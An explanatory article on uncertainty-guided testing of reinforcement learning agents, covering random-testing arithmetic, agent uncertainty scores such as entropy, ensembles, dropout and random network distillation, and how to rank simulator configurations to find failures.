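# Uncertainty-guided search for failures in reinforcement learning agents

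## Why failures of trained agents are hard to find

Uncertainty-guided search is a method for testing agents trained by reinforcement learning, i.e. by trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. Such an agent can do its task correctly thousands of times and then crash, fall over or get stuck from one unlucky starting condition. Testers want to find these failures in a simulator before they happen elsewhere. They can pick starting conditions at random or use some measure to guide the choice. In uncertainty-guided search, the tester concentrates the available runs where a measure of uncertainty is high.

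### A parking agent and its tests

Reinforcement learning problems usually take the form of a Markov decision process. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) write it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ) in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, R is the reward for each step, and γ is a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. The policy is the agent's learned rule for picking an action in each state, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward over time.

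For example, *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) describes an agent trained to park a car in a simulated car park with 20 slots. The agent has two continuous actions, throttle and steering. At every step it receives a penalty proportional to its distance from the target slot. It also gets a bonus for reaching the slot and a large penalty for hitting a parked car. An episode, or one run of the task, ends when the car is in the right slot with the right heading, when it collides, or when time runs out.

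The tester controls the environment configuration, the settings from which an episode starts. For the parking agent, these are the target slot, the occupied slots, and the car's initial heading and position. In one configuration, the car starts at the centre of the car park with heading 0, the target is slot 20, and parked cars occupy slots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13. Configurations with a parked car in the target slot are excluded because the task would be impossible. Even so, there are more than ten million possible combinations of target and occupied slots, before counting the car's initial heading and position.

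*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines a failure as any violation of the system's specification. The oracle is the check that determines whether an episode is a failure. For the parking agent, it reports a failure if the car collides or does not park in time. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) writes the outcome as c(x, Z), which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Here x is the configuration and Z stands for all the chance events that the tester neither sees nor controls. The agent's failure rate p is the average of c(x, Z) over Z and over configurations from the random generator.

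Even an oracle this simple needs care. Biagiola and Tonella also tested a walking humanoid and a car on a track, in simulators where the same configuration can pass on one run and fail on the next. They therefore ran each of those configurations ten times and counted a failure only if more than half the runs failed. Results logged during training may also not hold for the finished agent. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 4,547 configurations from a parking agent's training log and re-ran them with the finished agent. The outcome changed in 91 cases, 71 of them from failure to pass, and the failure rate dropped from 2.6% to 1.4%. Some configurations may also be impossible for any agent, so Kang and colleagues accept a failure as valid only if a second, independently trained policy completes the task from the same configuration.

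The testing budget is the number of simulator runs, or the computing time, that the tester may use. The hit rate is the share of executed tests that end in failure. Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 runs on the parking agent and counted only failures not already in the training log. Random testing found 0.5 failures on average, a hit rate of 1%. Their best method, which uses a learned failure predictor, found 14.5, or 29%.

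### The arithmetic of random testing

Suppose that the tester draws configurations independently and that each test fails with probability p. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, and the first failure takes 1/p tests on average. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p this comes to about 3/p, or three times the average wait. The table applies the two formulas to agents from the literature, except in the last row, which is hypothetical. Kang and colleagues estimated the first, second and fourth rates from 1,000 random configurations each. The parking rate is the one Xu and colleagues obtained by re-running, and the humanoid rate is the median for five agents that Uesato and colleagues tested.

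| Agent | Failure rate p | Average tests to first failure | Tests for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (CARLA) | 7.2% | 14 | 41 |
| Two-legged robot (BipedalWalker) | 1.6% | 63 | 186 |
| Parking | 1.4% | 71 | 213 |
| Car climbing a hill (MountainCar) | 1.1% | 91 | 271 |
| Standing humanoid | 1 in 110,000 | 110,000 | about 330,000 |
| Hypothetical agent | 0.001% | 100,000 | about 300,000 |

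For the first four agents random testing is a nuisance at worst, at least where a run is cheap. The humanoid is another matter. Its training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a tester who wanted to be 95% sure of seeing it fall once would have to run it for longer than it took to train. Uesato and colleagues put the average wait for a failure at 77 hours, in a simulator they describe as relatively cheap. Some simulators need tens of seconds per run. At 30 seconds each, 300,000 tests in sequence would take 104 days. (Their appendix has a slip on this point: it gives the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p tests as more than 50%, whereas the formula beside it makes it e^−2, about 13.5%.)

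By the same formula, a tester who sees n passes and no failures can rule out with 95% confidence only failure rates above roughly 3/n. Biagiola and Tonella trained their parking agent until it had succeeded in each of its last 100 episodes. An agent with a failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of doing that, and random testing of the finished agent found about one failure in 100 tests. Uesato and colleagues met the problem on a larger scale when they tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent. By the end of the random evaluation, 36 of them had never failed, so the tester had no grounds for choosing among those 36.

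Testers need something to guide the search, but the obvious guides are weak when failures are rare. Low reward often accompanies failure, but *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that a well-trained agent earns consistently high rewards, which leaves little signal to follow. Pass/fail outcomes also give no direction to a search that has seen only passes. Corso and colleagues describe cost functions that measure how close an episode came to failure, such as the distance by which a vehicle missed an obstacle. These can work well, but someone has to design one for each application. Adaptive random testing needs neither rewards nor a custom cost function. It assumes that failures lie in connected regions and picks new tests far from those that have passed, but it uses no information about what the agent has learned.

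### Two distinctions about uncertainty

An uncertainty score is supposed to supply that information. The word covers several things, however, and the differences matter for testing.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. Suppose that slot 17 was never the target during the parking agent's training. The agent then has to rely on its experience with other slots when it drives to slot 17, and a few hundred episodes with the new target would reduce its uncertainty. *SEVI* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning with real robots, reports an experiment that measured this effect. A robot inserting a USB plug tended to get stuck in a narrow position between two neighbouring ports. The experimenters trained their uncertainty estimator from scratch with different amounts of data from that region, using three random seeds for each amount, and evaluated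 it on the same 50 held-out trajectories. Epistemic uncertainty fell consistently as the amount of data increased.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more data does not remove it. For example, the tyres may sometimes grip and sometimes slide on a wet patch in the car park. After ten thousand crossings, the agent may have a very good estimate of how often the car slides, but it still cannot be sure whether the car will slide next time. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists random rewards, random transitions between states and randomness in the policy as sources of this uncertainty. According to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024), what is aleatoric in one model may be epistemic in another. If the car had a moisture sensor, the agent could learn to predict some of the slides that had looked random.

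The other distinction is between the agent's uncertainty and the tester's. Agent uncertainty is a score of how unsure the tested agent is about its action or about the value of a state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. This score depends on the agent's training. Tester uncertainty is how unsure the tester's own model is about whether the agent will fail a given test, and it depends on the tests whose results the tester already has.

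Agent uncertainty and tester uncertainty can easily differ. If the car starts where it can pass a parked vehicle equally well on the left or the right, the policy may give both manoeuvres similar weight, so agent uncertainty is high. But a tester who has watched thirty such runs end safely has hardly any doubt about the next one. If the car starts where the policy steers firmly into a parked car, agent uncertainty is low. Tester uncertainty may be high before anyone has tried a similar start, but after a few crashes it is low too, because the outcome has become predictable. High uncertainty of either kind is therefore not the same as a high probability of failure.

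### The hypothesis

The method is based on the hypothesis that agents should fail where they have learned least. It works only if the uncertainty score is high where the agent has little experience and failures are more common there than elsewhere.

There is direct evidence for the first claim, though only from a toy problem. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) describes an experiment on Deep Sea, a 30 × 30 grid used to study exploration. The experimenters collected 100 episodes with a random policy and compared the number of visits to each state with the estimated uncertainty about the values of actions there. Uncertainty generally fell as visits increased, and it was much higher in states that were never visited.

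The second claim is harder to support. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes close to it, stating that an agent "should assign higher uncertainty to environments where it does not generalize". But this is a standard the paper uses to test several methods of estimating uncertainty, and a given trained agent may not meet it.

An agent's uncertainty might not lead a search to its failures, for at least two reasons. A learned model can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike its training data, as *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and a search that follows uncertainty would then miss those failures. An agent may also have ample experience of a situation and still handle it badly because the situation is difficult. Biagiola and Tonella replayed parking configurations on which the agent had failed during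 training, this time with the finished agent. It failed 31 times on average, more often than on the new configurations from either of their two best search methods (13 and 27). The agent had met the replayed configurations before, but one earlier visit is not much experience, so the result fits a shortage of data about as well as it fits a hard manoeuvre. Telling these two explanations apart would require measuring the agent's uncertainty on the failing configurations and comparing it with its uncertainty on those that pass.

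### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a simpler method that a tester runs under the same conditions as a new method to find out how much of the result comes from the new method's additional components. The choice of baseline can greatly change the size of the claimed improvement. On the parking agent, the best method in the study by Xu and colleagues found 29 times as many new failures as random testing, but only 29% more than the strongest rival that also used a learned predictor, which found 11.2.

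New methods for finding failures should at least be compared with random testing, but often they aren't. Kang and colleagues observe that researchers rarely include it when they evaluate fuzzing (testing by generating and mutating many inputs), although on simple tasks it does better than many of the methods they propose. When failures are very rare, almost any guided method will beat random testing, so a win over it proves little. Uesato and colleagues added a simple alternative for comparison, replaying the configurations that had caused failures in training, most recent first. For the humanoid, random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find a failure, and replay needed about 10,000. Not every guided method would beat replay, but their learned predictor did, needing only 33 episodes.

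The agent's uncertainty is a natural score for ranking configurations. In the simplest case, the tester can get it directly from the agent's own network, without a record of past failures or a second model to train. By comparison, the predictor behind the best parking result is an ensemble of ten models that each take about 20 minutes to train. If ranking configurations by the agent's uncertainty found as many failures in the same 50 runs, training the ensemble would not have helped find more failures, and comparing the predictor only with random testing would not show this.

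## Measuring how unsure an agent is

Testers can compute an agent's uncertainty from its output, from disagreement among several networks, or from how unfamiliar a state is. These scores require different levels of access to the agent. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three levels. White-box testers can use the agent's internals and its training data, data-box testers can use only the training data, and black-box testers can use neither. Most of the scores below require white-box or data-box access.

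### The agent's own output

Many policies output a probability π(a|s) for each action a in state s. The agent then draws an action from this distribution or takes the most probable one. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads the probability:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

The entropy of the agent's action distribution is 0 if one action has all the probability. With four actions, it reaches its maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39, when all four are equally probable.

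The action margin uses only the two most probable actions, a₁ and a₂:

m(s) = π(a₁|s) − π(a₂|s)

A low margin means high uncertainty. Zolfagharian and colleagues average the margin over all states in an episode and call the result the certainty level.

Suppose a simplified parking agent can steer left, go straight, brake or steer right. As the car approaches its slot, the policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.28 + 0.15 = 1.14, and the margin is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. Both scores take almost no extra computation, because the agent already computes the probabilities in order to act. The tester only needs to be able to read them.

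Entropy and margin measure a mixture of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A policy may be nearly uniform because several actions are equally good, as when the car can pass a parked vehicle on either side. More training would then give the agent no reason to prefer one of them. But early in training, a policy can have the same entropy because the agent has not yet learned what its actions do.

The training algorithm also affects entropy values. Soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation, two common algorithms, use entropy maximisation to make agents explore, as *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) notes. The entropy of the finished policy partly reflects how strongly the developers rewarded randomness, so a value of 0.9 may be high for one agent and ordinary for another.

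Entropy and margin cannot measure how unsure a deterministic policy is. In the notation of *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), such a policy gives probability 1 to the chosen action and 0 to all others, so its entropy is 0 and its margin is 1 in every state, including the one just before a crash.

Some deterministic agents have other numbers that a tester can use. A deep Q-network outputs an action value Q(s, a) for each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The agent takes the action with the highest value. The gap between the best and second-best values is

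g(s) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

This gap in estimated value takes as little computation as the margin, but it is measured in units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten would make every gap ten times as large without changing the best action in any state. A small gap often means that the choice between the two actions hardly matters, which can be true however much experience the agent has. But errors in the estimated values can also make the gap too small or too large, so this measure, too, mixes how much the choice matters with how inaccurate the estimates are.

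Zolfagharian and colleagues tested deep Q-learning agents and assumed deterministic policies, yet their certainty level requires probabilities. A tester can convert values into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). The tester is free to choose the temperature τ, but the choice affects the margin between the probabilities. For two actions with values of 10 and 9, the margin is 0.46 at τ = 1 but only 0.05 at τ = 10. With more than two actions, changing τ can also change which of two states has the smaller margin. The raw gap between values does not depend on τ.

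For continuous actions, such as throttle and steering, a policy typically outputs a mean and a standard deviation σ for each action. If the distributions are normal and independent, each action contributes ½ ln(2πeσ²) to the entropy. The margin is undefined because a continuous range has no second-best action.

### Disagreement among trained networks

With several networks, a tester can separate two sources of variation. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the standard decomposition, in which θ stands for the weights of a network and D for the training data:

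Var(a | s, D) = E_θ[Var(a | s, θ)] + Var_θ[E(a | s, θ)]

The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty, the average variance within each network. The second is the epistemic uncertainty, the variance between the networks' average actions.

For example, let −1 stand for steering left and +1 for steering right. If five networks each steer left and right equally often, the variance within each is 1. Their average actions are all 0, so there is no variance between them. If instead three networks always steer right and two always steer left, the variance within each is 0 and the variance between them is 0.96. The total variance is almost the same in both cases, but the networks disagree only in the second.

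*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual estimate of ensemble disagreement. For M networks f₁, …, f_M with average output μ, it is

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

The textbook applies the formula to networks that model how the environment responds to an action, but it works for any networks with numerical outputs.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used ensembles to monitor an agent that chooses the picture quality for streaming video. They wanted the system to switch to a simple rule when the agent became too unsure. For their policy ensemble, they trained several agents in the same environment, changing only the initial weights, and computed

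U_π(s) = Σᵢ KL(πᵢ(·|s) ‖ π̄(·|s))

Here π̄ is the average of the agents' action distributions, and KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Dividing U_π by the number of agents gives the entropy of the average policy minus the average entropy of the individual policies. So if all the agents have the same near-uniform policy, U_π is 0 even though each agent's policy has high entropy.

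This deals with only part of the problem of equally good actions. If the car can pass an obstacle safely on either side, one agent may learn always to pass on the left and another always on the right, and more training may not make them agree. Rotman and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with their agents, and that this is why the policy ensemble did worse than their other scores. Another problem for testers is that the additional agents are not the agent under test. Their disagreement shows that the same training procedure can produce different behaviour in a state, but the tested agent's behaviour there may be good.

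A value ensemble avoids both difficulties, because all its members estimate values for the same agent. If Vᵢ(s) is network i's estimate for state s, and V̄(s) is the average estimate, then

U_V(s) = Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s) − V̄(s)|

The tester can train these networks on a log of the states, actions and rewards from the agent's training, so data-box access is enough even if the agent has no value function. The networks' disagreement is mainly epistemic, because with enough data they should all converge on the same average reward, even where individual outcomes are random. But highly variable rewards slow this convergence, so randomness in the environment still has some influence on the score.

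Suppose five value networks predict 5, 9, 10, 11 and 15 for the car approaching its slot. The average is 10, and the distances from it are 5, 1, 0, 1 and 5, which add up to U_V = 12. The textbook formula, which averages squared distances, gives 10.4. Rotman and colleagues also trained five networks but discarded the two outputs farthest from the average before computing the score. In the example, that leaves 9, 10 and 11, and U_V falls to 2. They then based the decision to switch to the simple rule on how much the score had varied over the last five decisions, rather than on its level.

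Scoring a decision took about 3 ms with the policy ensemble and 4 ms with the value ensemble. Training took far longer, at about eight hours for each agent and four for each value network. Training five agents one after another would take 40 hours. If a simulator run takes 30 seconds, 4,800 random tests could be run in that time, enough to find about 67 failures of an agent with a failure rate of 1.4%. Training times differ between tasks, but a comparison that left them out would make the ensemble look more efficient than it is.

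### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, a method from 2016, the tester leaves it on, passes the same state through the network many times and measures the variance of the outputs. This variance, like ensemble disagreement, is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The formula is the same, with random passes in place of separately trained networks.

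The tester needs white-box access and a network with dropout layers. Lee and Har point out that the method therefore cannot be used directly on large robot policies trained without dropout. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the method with ensembles on a network that steers a simulated car from camera images. The network had learned by imitating human drivers, not by reinforcement learning. They added a dropout layer between each of its layers and had to retrain the network. They excluded versions with a dropout rate above 0.40 because those could not complete a lap.

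Retraining is a serious drawback for failure search because it produces a new agent, which may fail in different places from the one the tester wanted to examine. The size of the score also depends on the dropout rate, which is a free choice.

Once a suitable network exists, computation time depends on the number of passes. Grewal and colleagues measured 13.6 ms per image for 32 dropout passes and 46.9 ms for 128. Ensembles took 2.5 ms with five networks and 17.7 ms with 50. Both methods took roughly 0.35 to 0.5 ms per pass, so dropout is not inherently slower, though their dropout versions used more passes. Dropout needs less training and storage because it uses only one network.

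Grewal and colleagues write that ensembles can account for uncertainty in the data as well as in the model. This is possible if each network outputs a full probability distribution. If each outputs only a single predicted value, their disagreement does not reflect noise that all the networks have learned to average out.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation measures how unfamiliar a state is, without using the agent's actions or values. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced it as a way to encourage exploration during training. It uses two networks that turn a state into a list of numbers. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output on a set of training states. The score is the remaining error:

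e(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The target's output is arbitrary and only gives the predictor something to learn. The predictor's error should be low for states similar to its training data and high for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues illustrated this by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with one other digit and keeping the total number of images constant. Predictors trained on more examples of the other digit had lower error on new images of that digit.

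"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four reasons why a predictor may be wrong: it had too few similar examples, the quantity it predicts is random, it lacks the necessary information or capacity, or its training did not reach the best solution. In random network distillation, the target is deterministic and the predictor can represent it, which removes the second and third causes. The score therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, apart from any error due to imperfect training. The wet patch in the car park does not raise the score by itself, because the predictor does not have to predict where the car will end up.

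The meaning of the score depends on the predictor's training data. If the predictor learned from states in the agent's training, a high error marks a state that is unfamiliar to the agent. If it learned from states in past tests, a high error shows only that the state is new to the tester, and the agent may have already encountered it. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes a fuzzer that takes the second approach. Its predictor starts with random weights and learns only from states that occur during fuzzing.

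Slot 17 was the target missing from the parking agent's training. If the tester has already run thirty tests with it, a predictor trained on the agent's experience should have a high error on the states in those tests, and one trained on the tests should have a low error. The errors should be reversed for a slot that was common in training but that the tester has not tried. Only the predictor trained on the agent's experience measures agent uncertainty. The one trained on the tests is closer to measuring tester uncertainty, but its error doesn't depend on whether the tests passed or failed.

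The predictor can also be trained on other data. Lee and Har used random network distillation as a comparison method and trained the predictor only on successful runs, so a high error meant a state was unlike those in known successes. A tester without the training log could run the finished agent and train the predictor on the states it visits. But the agent may have learned a lot early in training from states it now avoids, and these would wrongly count as unfamiliar.

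Until recently it was unclear how this score related to ensemble disagreement. Burda and colleagues had suggested that each number in the output acts like one ensemble member. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the two networks are infinitely wide and output K numbers each, half the mean squared error has exactly the same probability distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. On a small artificial problem, with 512 outputs and 512 ensemble members, the difference between the two measures shrank sharply as the networks became wider. The paper leaves open the exact relationship for networks of finite width.

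The method can detect that an agent lacks experience, but not that it learned the wrong thing from ample experience. The variance formula contains the training inputs but not the labels, i.e. the correct answers that the ensemble learned, and random network distillation has no access to the labels. If two parking agents had visited the same states, and one had learned to park while the other had learned to crash, their scores would be identical.

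The method takes little compute, since the tester trains one predictor and then runs each network once per state. However, the result is sensitive to implementation details. Burda and colleagues rescale every input and clip it to between −5 and 5, because a target with frozen weights cannot adapt to the scale of the data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that seemingly small choices about the random target and the training can substantially affect the quality of the estimate. *Self-supervised network distillation* warns that the error can fade everywhere as the predictor keeps learning, and the tester could then no longer use it to rank states. The size of the error is also hard to interpret. According to *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), it is not a count of visits, and the rate at which it falls with repeated visits depends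 on the details of training, so a state with half the error of another has not necessarily had twice as many visits.

### Small changes to the weights

Few of these scores suit the large vision-language-action models that control some recent robots. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into continuous movements. Many provide no action probabilities, their developers may not have used dropout, and training several copies takes a lot of compute. Lee and Har therefore start from a single trained model, make small random changes to its weights and measure how much its actions change.

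For a weight matrix W₀ with d_out rows and d_in columns, the k-th change is

ΔW⁽ᵏ⁾ = (σ/√d_in) A⁽ᵏ⁾(B⁽ᵏ⁾)ᵀ

The matrix A⁽ᵏ⁾ has d_out rows, B⁽ᵏ⁾ has d_in rows, and both have r columns. Their entries are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of the change. Lee and Har use r = 64, which keeps the two matrices small. For a square matrix with 2,048 rows, they would contain about 262,000 numbers together, compared with 4.2 million if every entry of the change were drawn separately.

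Lee and Har use K = 5 versions of the model, the original and four altered ones, and keep the same alterations throughout an episode. All five receive the same images and instruction. If the model uses random noise to generate its actions, all five also receive the same noise, so that any difference in their actions comes from the weights. Each version outputs a sequence of H future actions with d components each. In their simulations with π0.5, their main test model, there were ten actions with seven components, such as the movement of the arm along one axis. The score is the variance across the five versions, averaged over all components and future actions:

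u = (1/(Hd)) Σₕ Σⱼ Varₖ[aₕ,ⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾]

They then average the last five scores to smooth out brief jumps. The robot carries out only the original model's actions.

Lee and Har compare this with the reverse procedure, which keeps the weights constant and varies the noise. The spread of the outputs then shows how many different actions are plausible under one model. Lee and Har class this spread as mainly aleatoric, and it can replace entropy when a model doesn't output probabilities.

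Changing the weights is intended to measure epistemic uncertainty. Training data should determine the model's behaviour in familiar situations, so versions of the model with slightly different weights should agree there. Lee and Har offer this as an intuition without proving it. It could fail because the random changes do not depend on how much data the model had for a particular situation. If the model is close to switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, a small change may flip its choice even after extensive training.

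The method needs no retraining, but it does need access to the weights, five passes instead of one, and a suitable strength σ. The best σ in simulation was 0.6 for π0.5 and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT, a second model. For a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 50 real-robot demonstrations, it was 0.1, chosen by checking how well the score separated 10 failed runs from 20 successful ones. At σ = 0.3, the separation was worse than guessing. A tester whose agent almost never fails would not have ten failures to use in choosing σ this way.

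### Access and cost

The table lists what a tester needs for each score. The extra cost is what comes on top of running the agent normally.

| Score | What the tester needs | Extra cost | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, action margin | Action probabilities | Almost none | Mixture |
| Gap between action values | Action values | Almost none | Mixture |
| Policy ensemble | Training environment and procedure | Training several more agents | Mainly epistemic, but also differences between equally good policies |
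| Value ensemble | Log of states, actions and rewards | Training several value networks | Mainly epistemic |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Weights and dropout layers | Many passes per state, and retraining if there are no dropout layers | Approximately epistemic |
| Random network distillation on the agent's data | States from the agent's training | Training one predictor | Epistemic, but only about which states are familiar |
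| Weight perturbation | Weights | Five passes instead of one, and runs for choosing σ | Intended to be epistemic |

### Two states in different orders

The scores can even differ on which of two states is more uncertain. Suppose the simplified parking agent now has a parked vehicle straight ahead, which it can pass on either side. The policy gives a probability of 0.48 to steering left, 0.47 to steering right, 0.03 to braking and 0.02 to going straight. The entropy is 0.89 and the margin is 0.01. The five value networks predict 7, 8, 10, 12 and 13. The average is again 10, and the distances from it add up to 10. Without the two outputs farthest from the average, 8, 10 and 12 remain, and the distances add up to 4.

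| Score | Approaching the slot | Vehicle straight ahead | More uncertain state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.14 | 0.89 | Approaching the slot |
| Action margin (low means unsure) | 0.20 | 0.01 | Vehicle straight ahead |
| Value disagreement, all five networks | 12 | 10 | Approaching the slot |
| Value disagreement, farthest two removed | 2 | 4 | Vehicle straight ahead |

Entropy is higher on the approach to the slot because three of the four actions have a substantial probability. The margin compares only the two most probable actions, which are almost tied when the vehicle is straight ahead. The ranking by value disagreement changes when the extreme predictions are discarded, because two of them account for most of the disagreement on the approach to the slot. With the vehicle ahead, the predictions are more evenly spread. A tester with only one run left would therefore choose a different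 starting state depending on which score they used and, for value disagreement, whether they discarded the extreme predictions.

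## Turning an uncertainty score into a search

The simplest way to search with an uncertainty score is to rank candidate tests by it and run those at the top. The tester

1. draws a pool of environment configurations from the random generator,
2. computes the agent's uncertainty for each one,
3. runs the configurations with the highest scores,
4. records which runs the oracle counts as failures, and
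5. repeats from step 1 until the testing budget runs out.

The agent does not change during testing, so its scores stay fixed and the outcomes of earlier runs don't affect later rankings. Running the top 50 of 1,000 candidates is therefore much the same as running the top ten of 200 in each of five rounds.

Xu and colleagues used this procedure with the predicted probability of failure as the score instead of the agent's uncertainty. They ranked 3,000 parking configurations in about 30 seconds and ran the top 50, which revealed 6.6 new failures on average, compared with 0.5 for random testing. Ranking alone can work if the score is good, but the agent's uncertainty may be a worse score than a prediction trained on past failures.

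### A small run

Suppose the agent fails on 20 of the 1,000 candidates in the pool, or 2%, and the tester can run only 50 of them. Choosing at random, the tester finds 50 × 0.02 = 1 failure on average. If using the score triples the failure rate among the selected tests to 6%, the tester finds 50 × 0.06 = 3 on average.

| How the tester picks the 50 tests | Expected failures | Chance of finding none |
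|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 36% |
| By the score | 3 | 5% |
| 40 by the score, 10 at random | 2.6 | 7% |
| By a perfect score | 20 | 0% |

(The chances treat the tests as independent, which is close enough here.)

Tripling the hit rate makes the tester much less likely to find nothing, but 17 of the 20 failures are still among the 950 tests not run. A single trial may also not show the improvement. If one tester picks tests at random and another uses the score, the random tester finds at least as many failures about 22% of the time.

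### Scoring the start or the whole episode

The main practical difficulty is in step 2, because an uncertainty score applies to one state and an episode may contain hundreds. The fastest option is to score only the first state. The tester sets the simulator to the configuration, takes the agent's first observation and passes it through the network. This takes milliseconds, but an agent can be sure of its first action and very unsure fifty steps later. For example, a parked car beside the target slot may have little influence on how the parking agent pulls away.

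To score the later states, the tester has to know which ones the agent will reach. The direct way to find out is to run the episode, but that also reveals the outcome. In the small run above, scoring whole episodes would take 1,000 simulator runs. At 30 seconds each, that is more than eight hours, compared with 25 minutes for 50 runs. The 1,000 runs would also reveal all 20 failures, so the tester would no longer need the ranking.

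One way to avoid this problem is to predict the episode. Xu and colleagues trained a world model, a network that learns from the training log how the environment and the agent behave. It generates an imagined episode from a given configuration, and a second part of the model estimates whether that episode ends in failure. They also cut the imagined episodes short to see how much the later steps contribute. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a score ranks failures above passes. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. DonkeyCar is a simulated car that steers by camera.

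| Part of the episode used | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random ranking) | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.115 |
| Start only | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| First quarter | 0.051 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| First half | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| Full length | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |

Scoring the start was barely better than chance, partly because the failure estimate had been trained only on the last state of each episode. Xu and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the model's representation of the configuration, which reached 0.121 on parking, 0.205 on the humanoid and 0.177 on DonkeyCar without imagining the episode. On the humanoid, this is about as good as scoring the full episode. Xu and colleagues think this is because the robot's initial posture and speed largely determine whether it stays upright. On DonkeyCar, where the outcome depends on how the car handles the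 road ahead, the classifier is less than half as good as scoring the full episode.

These scores predict failure, and agent uncertainty might behave differently. Still, the results suggest that a start-only score is most useful when the start largely decides the outcome. They are also evidence against simulating only the first part of each episode as a compromise. Simulating the first quarter added little in two of the three environments, and simulating half of every candidate episode would use up most of the simulation time saved.

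A tester could also pass imagined states to the real agent and measure its uncertainty there. But the world model may be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, which this search is meant to find. Disagreement among several world models does not reliably reveal these inaccuracies. In an experiment in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement among five models correlated well with their prediction error in situations typical of the task policy (ρ = 0.678), but not in random ones (ρ = 0.027).

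### Mean or maximum

A tester who has scores for a whole episode must combine them into one number. Suppose the action margin in one 100-step episode is 0.90 at 97 steps and 0.05 at the other three, while in a second episode it is 0.80 throughout. The agent is less sure in the second episode if the tester compares mean margins (0.87 and 0.80), but less sure in the first if the tester compares the lowest margins (0.05 and 0.80).

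Scoring an episode by its most uncertain step works better when one bad decision can cause a crash, but a single odd value can then decide the ranking, and longer episodes have more chances to produce one. The mean over all steps is more stable but can hide a short critical phase. Xu and colleagues compared the two for predicted failure. The mean was better on parking (0.127 against 0.039), while the maximum was better on the humanoid (0.191 against 0.164) and DonkeyCar (0.217 against 0.155). Neither was as good as their own rule, which weights each step by the probability that the episode ends there. A tester using agent uncertainty would have to try both on each new task, or average over, say, the ten most uncertain steps.

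### Random tests and spacing

Reserving some runs for random tests protects against a misleading score, because random tests can still find failures if the score favours harmless situations. In the small run, replacing 10 of the 50 selected tests with random ones reduces the expected number of failures from 3 to 2.6. Only the random tests give an unbiased estimate of the agent's overall failure rate, but at a 2% failure rate ten of them produce just 0.2 failures on average, so a useful estimate takes many rounds.

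Similar configurations tend to have similar scores, so the top 50 may include thirty versions of the same awkward start. To avoid this, the tester can go down the ranking and skip any candidate that is too close to one already selected. This requires a way to measure the distance between configurations, which means deciding how many degrees of initial heading count as much as a metre of position.

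Xu and colleagues ran a genetic search on DonkeyCar that started from known failures. It produced 36.8 failures per trial on average, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures in the training log. When they grouped the remaining failures by how the car left the road, each trial covered only 1.1 groups on average. Ranking fresh candidates with the same model covered 4.8 groups.

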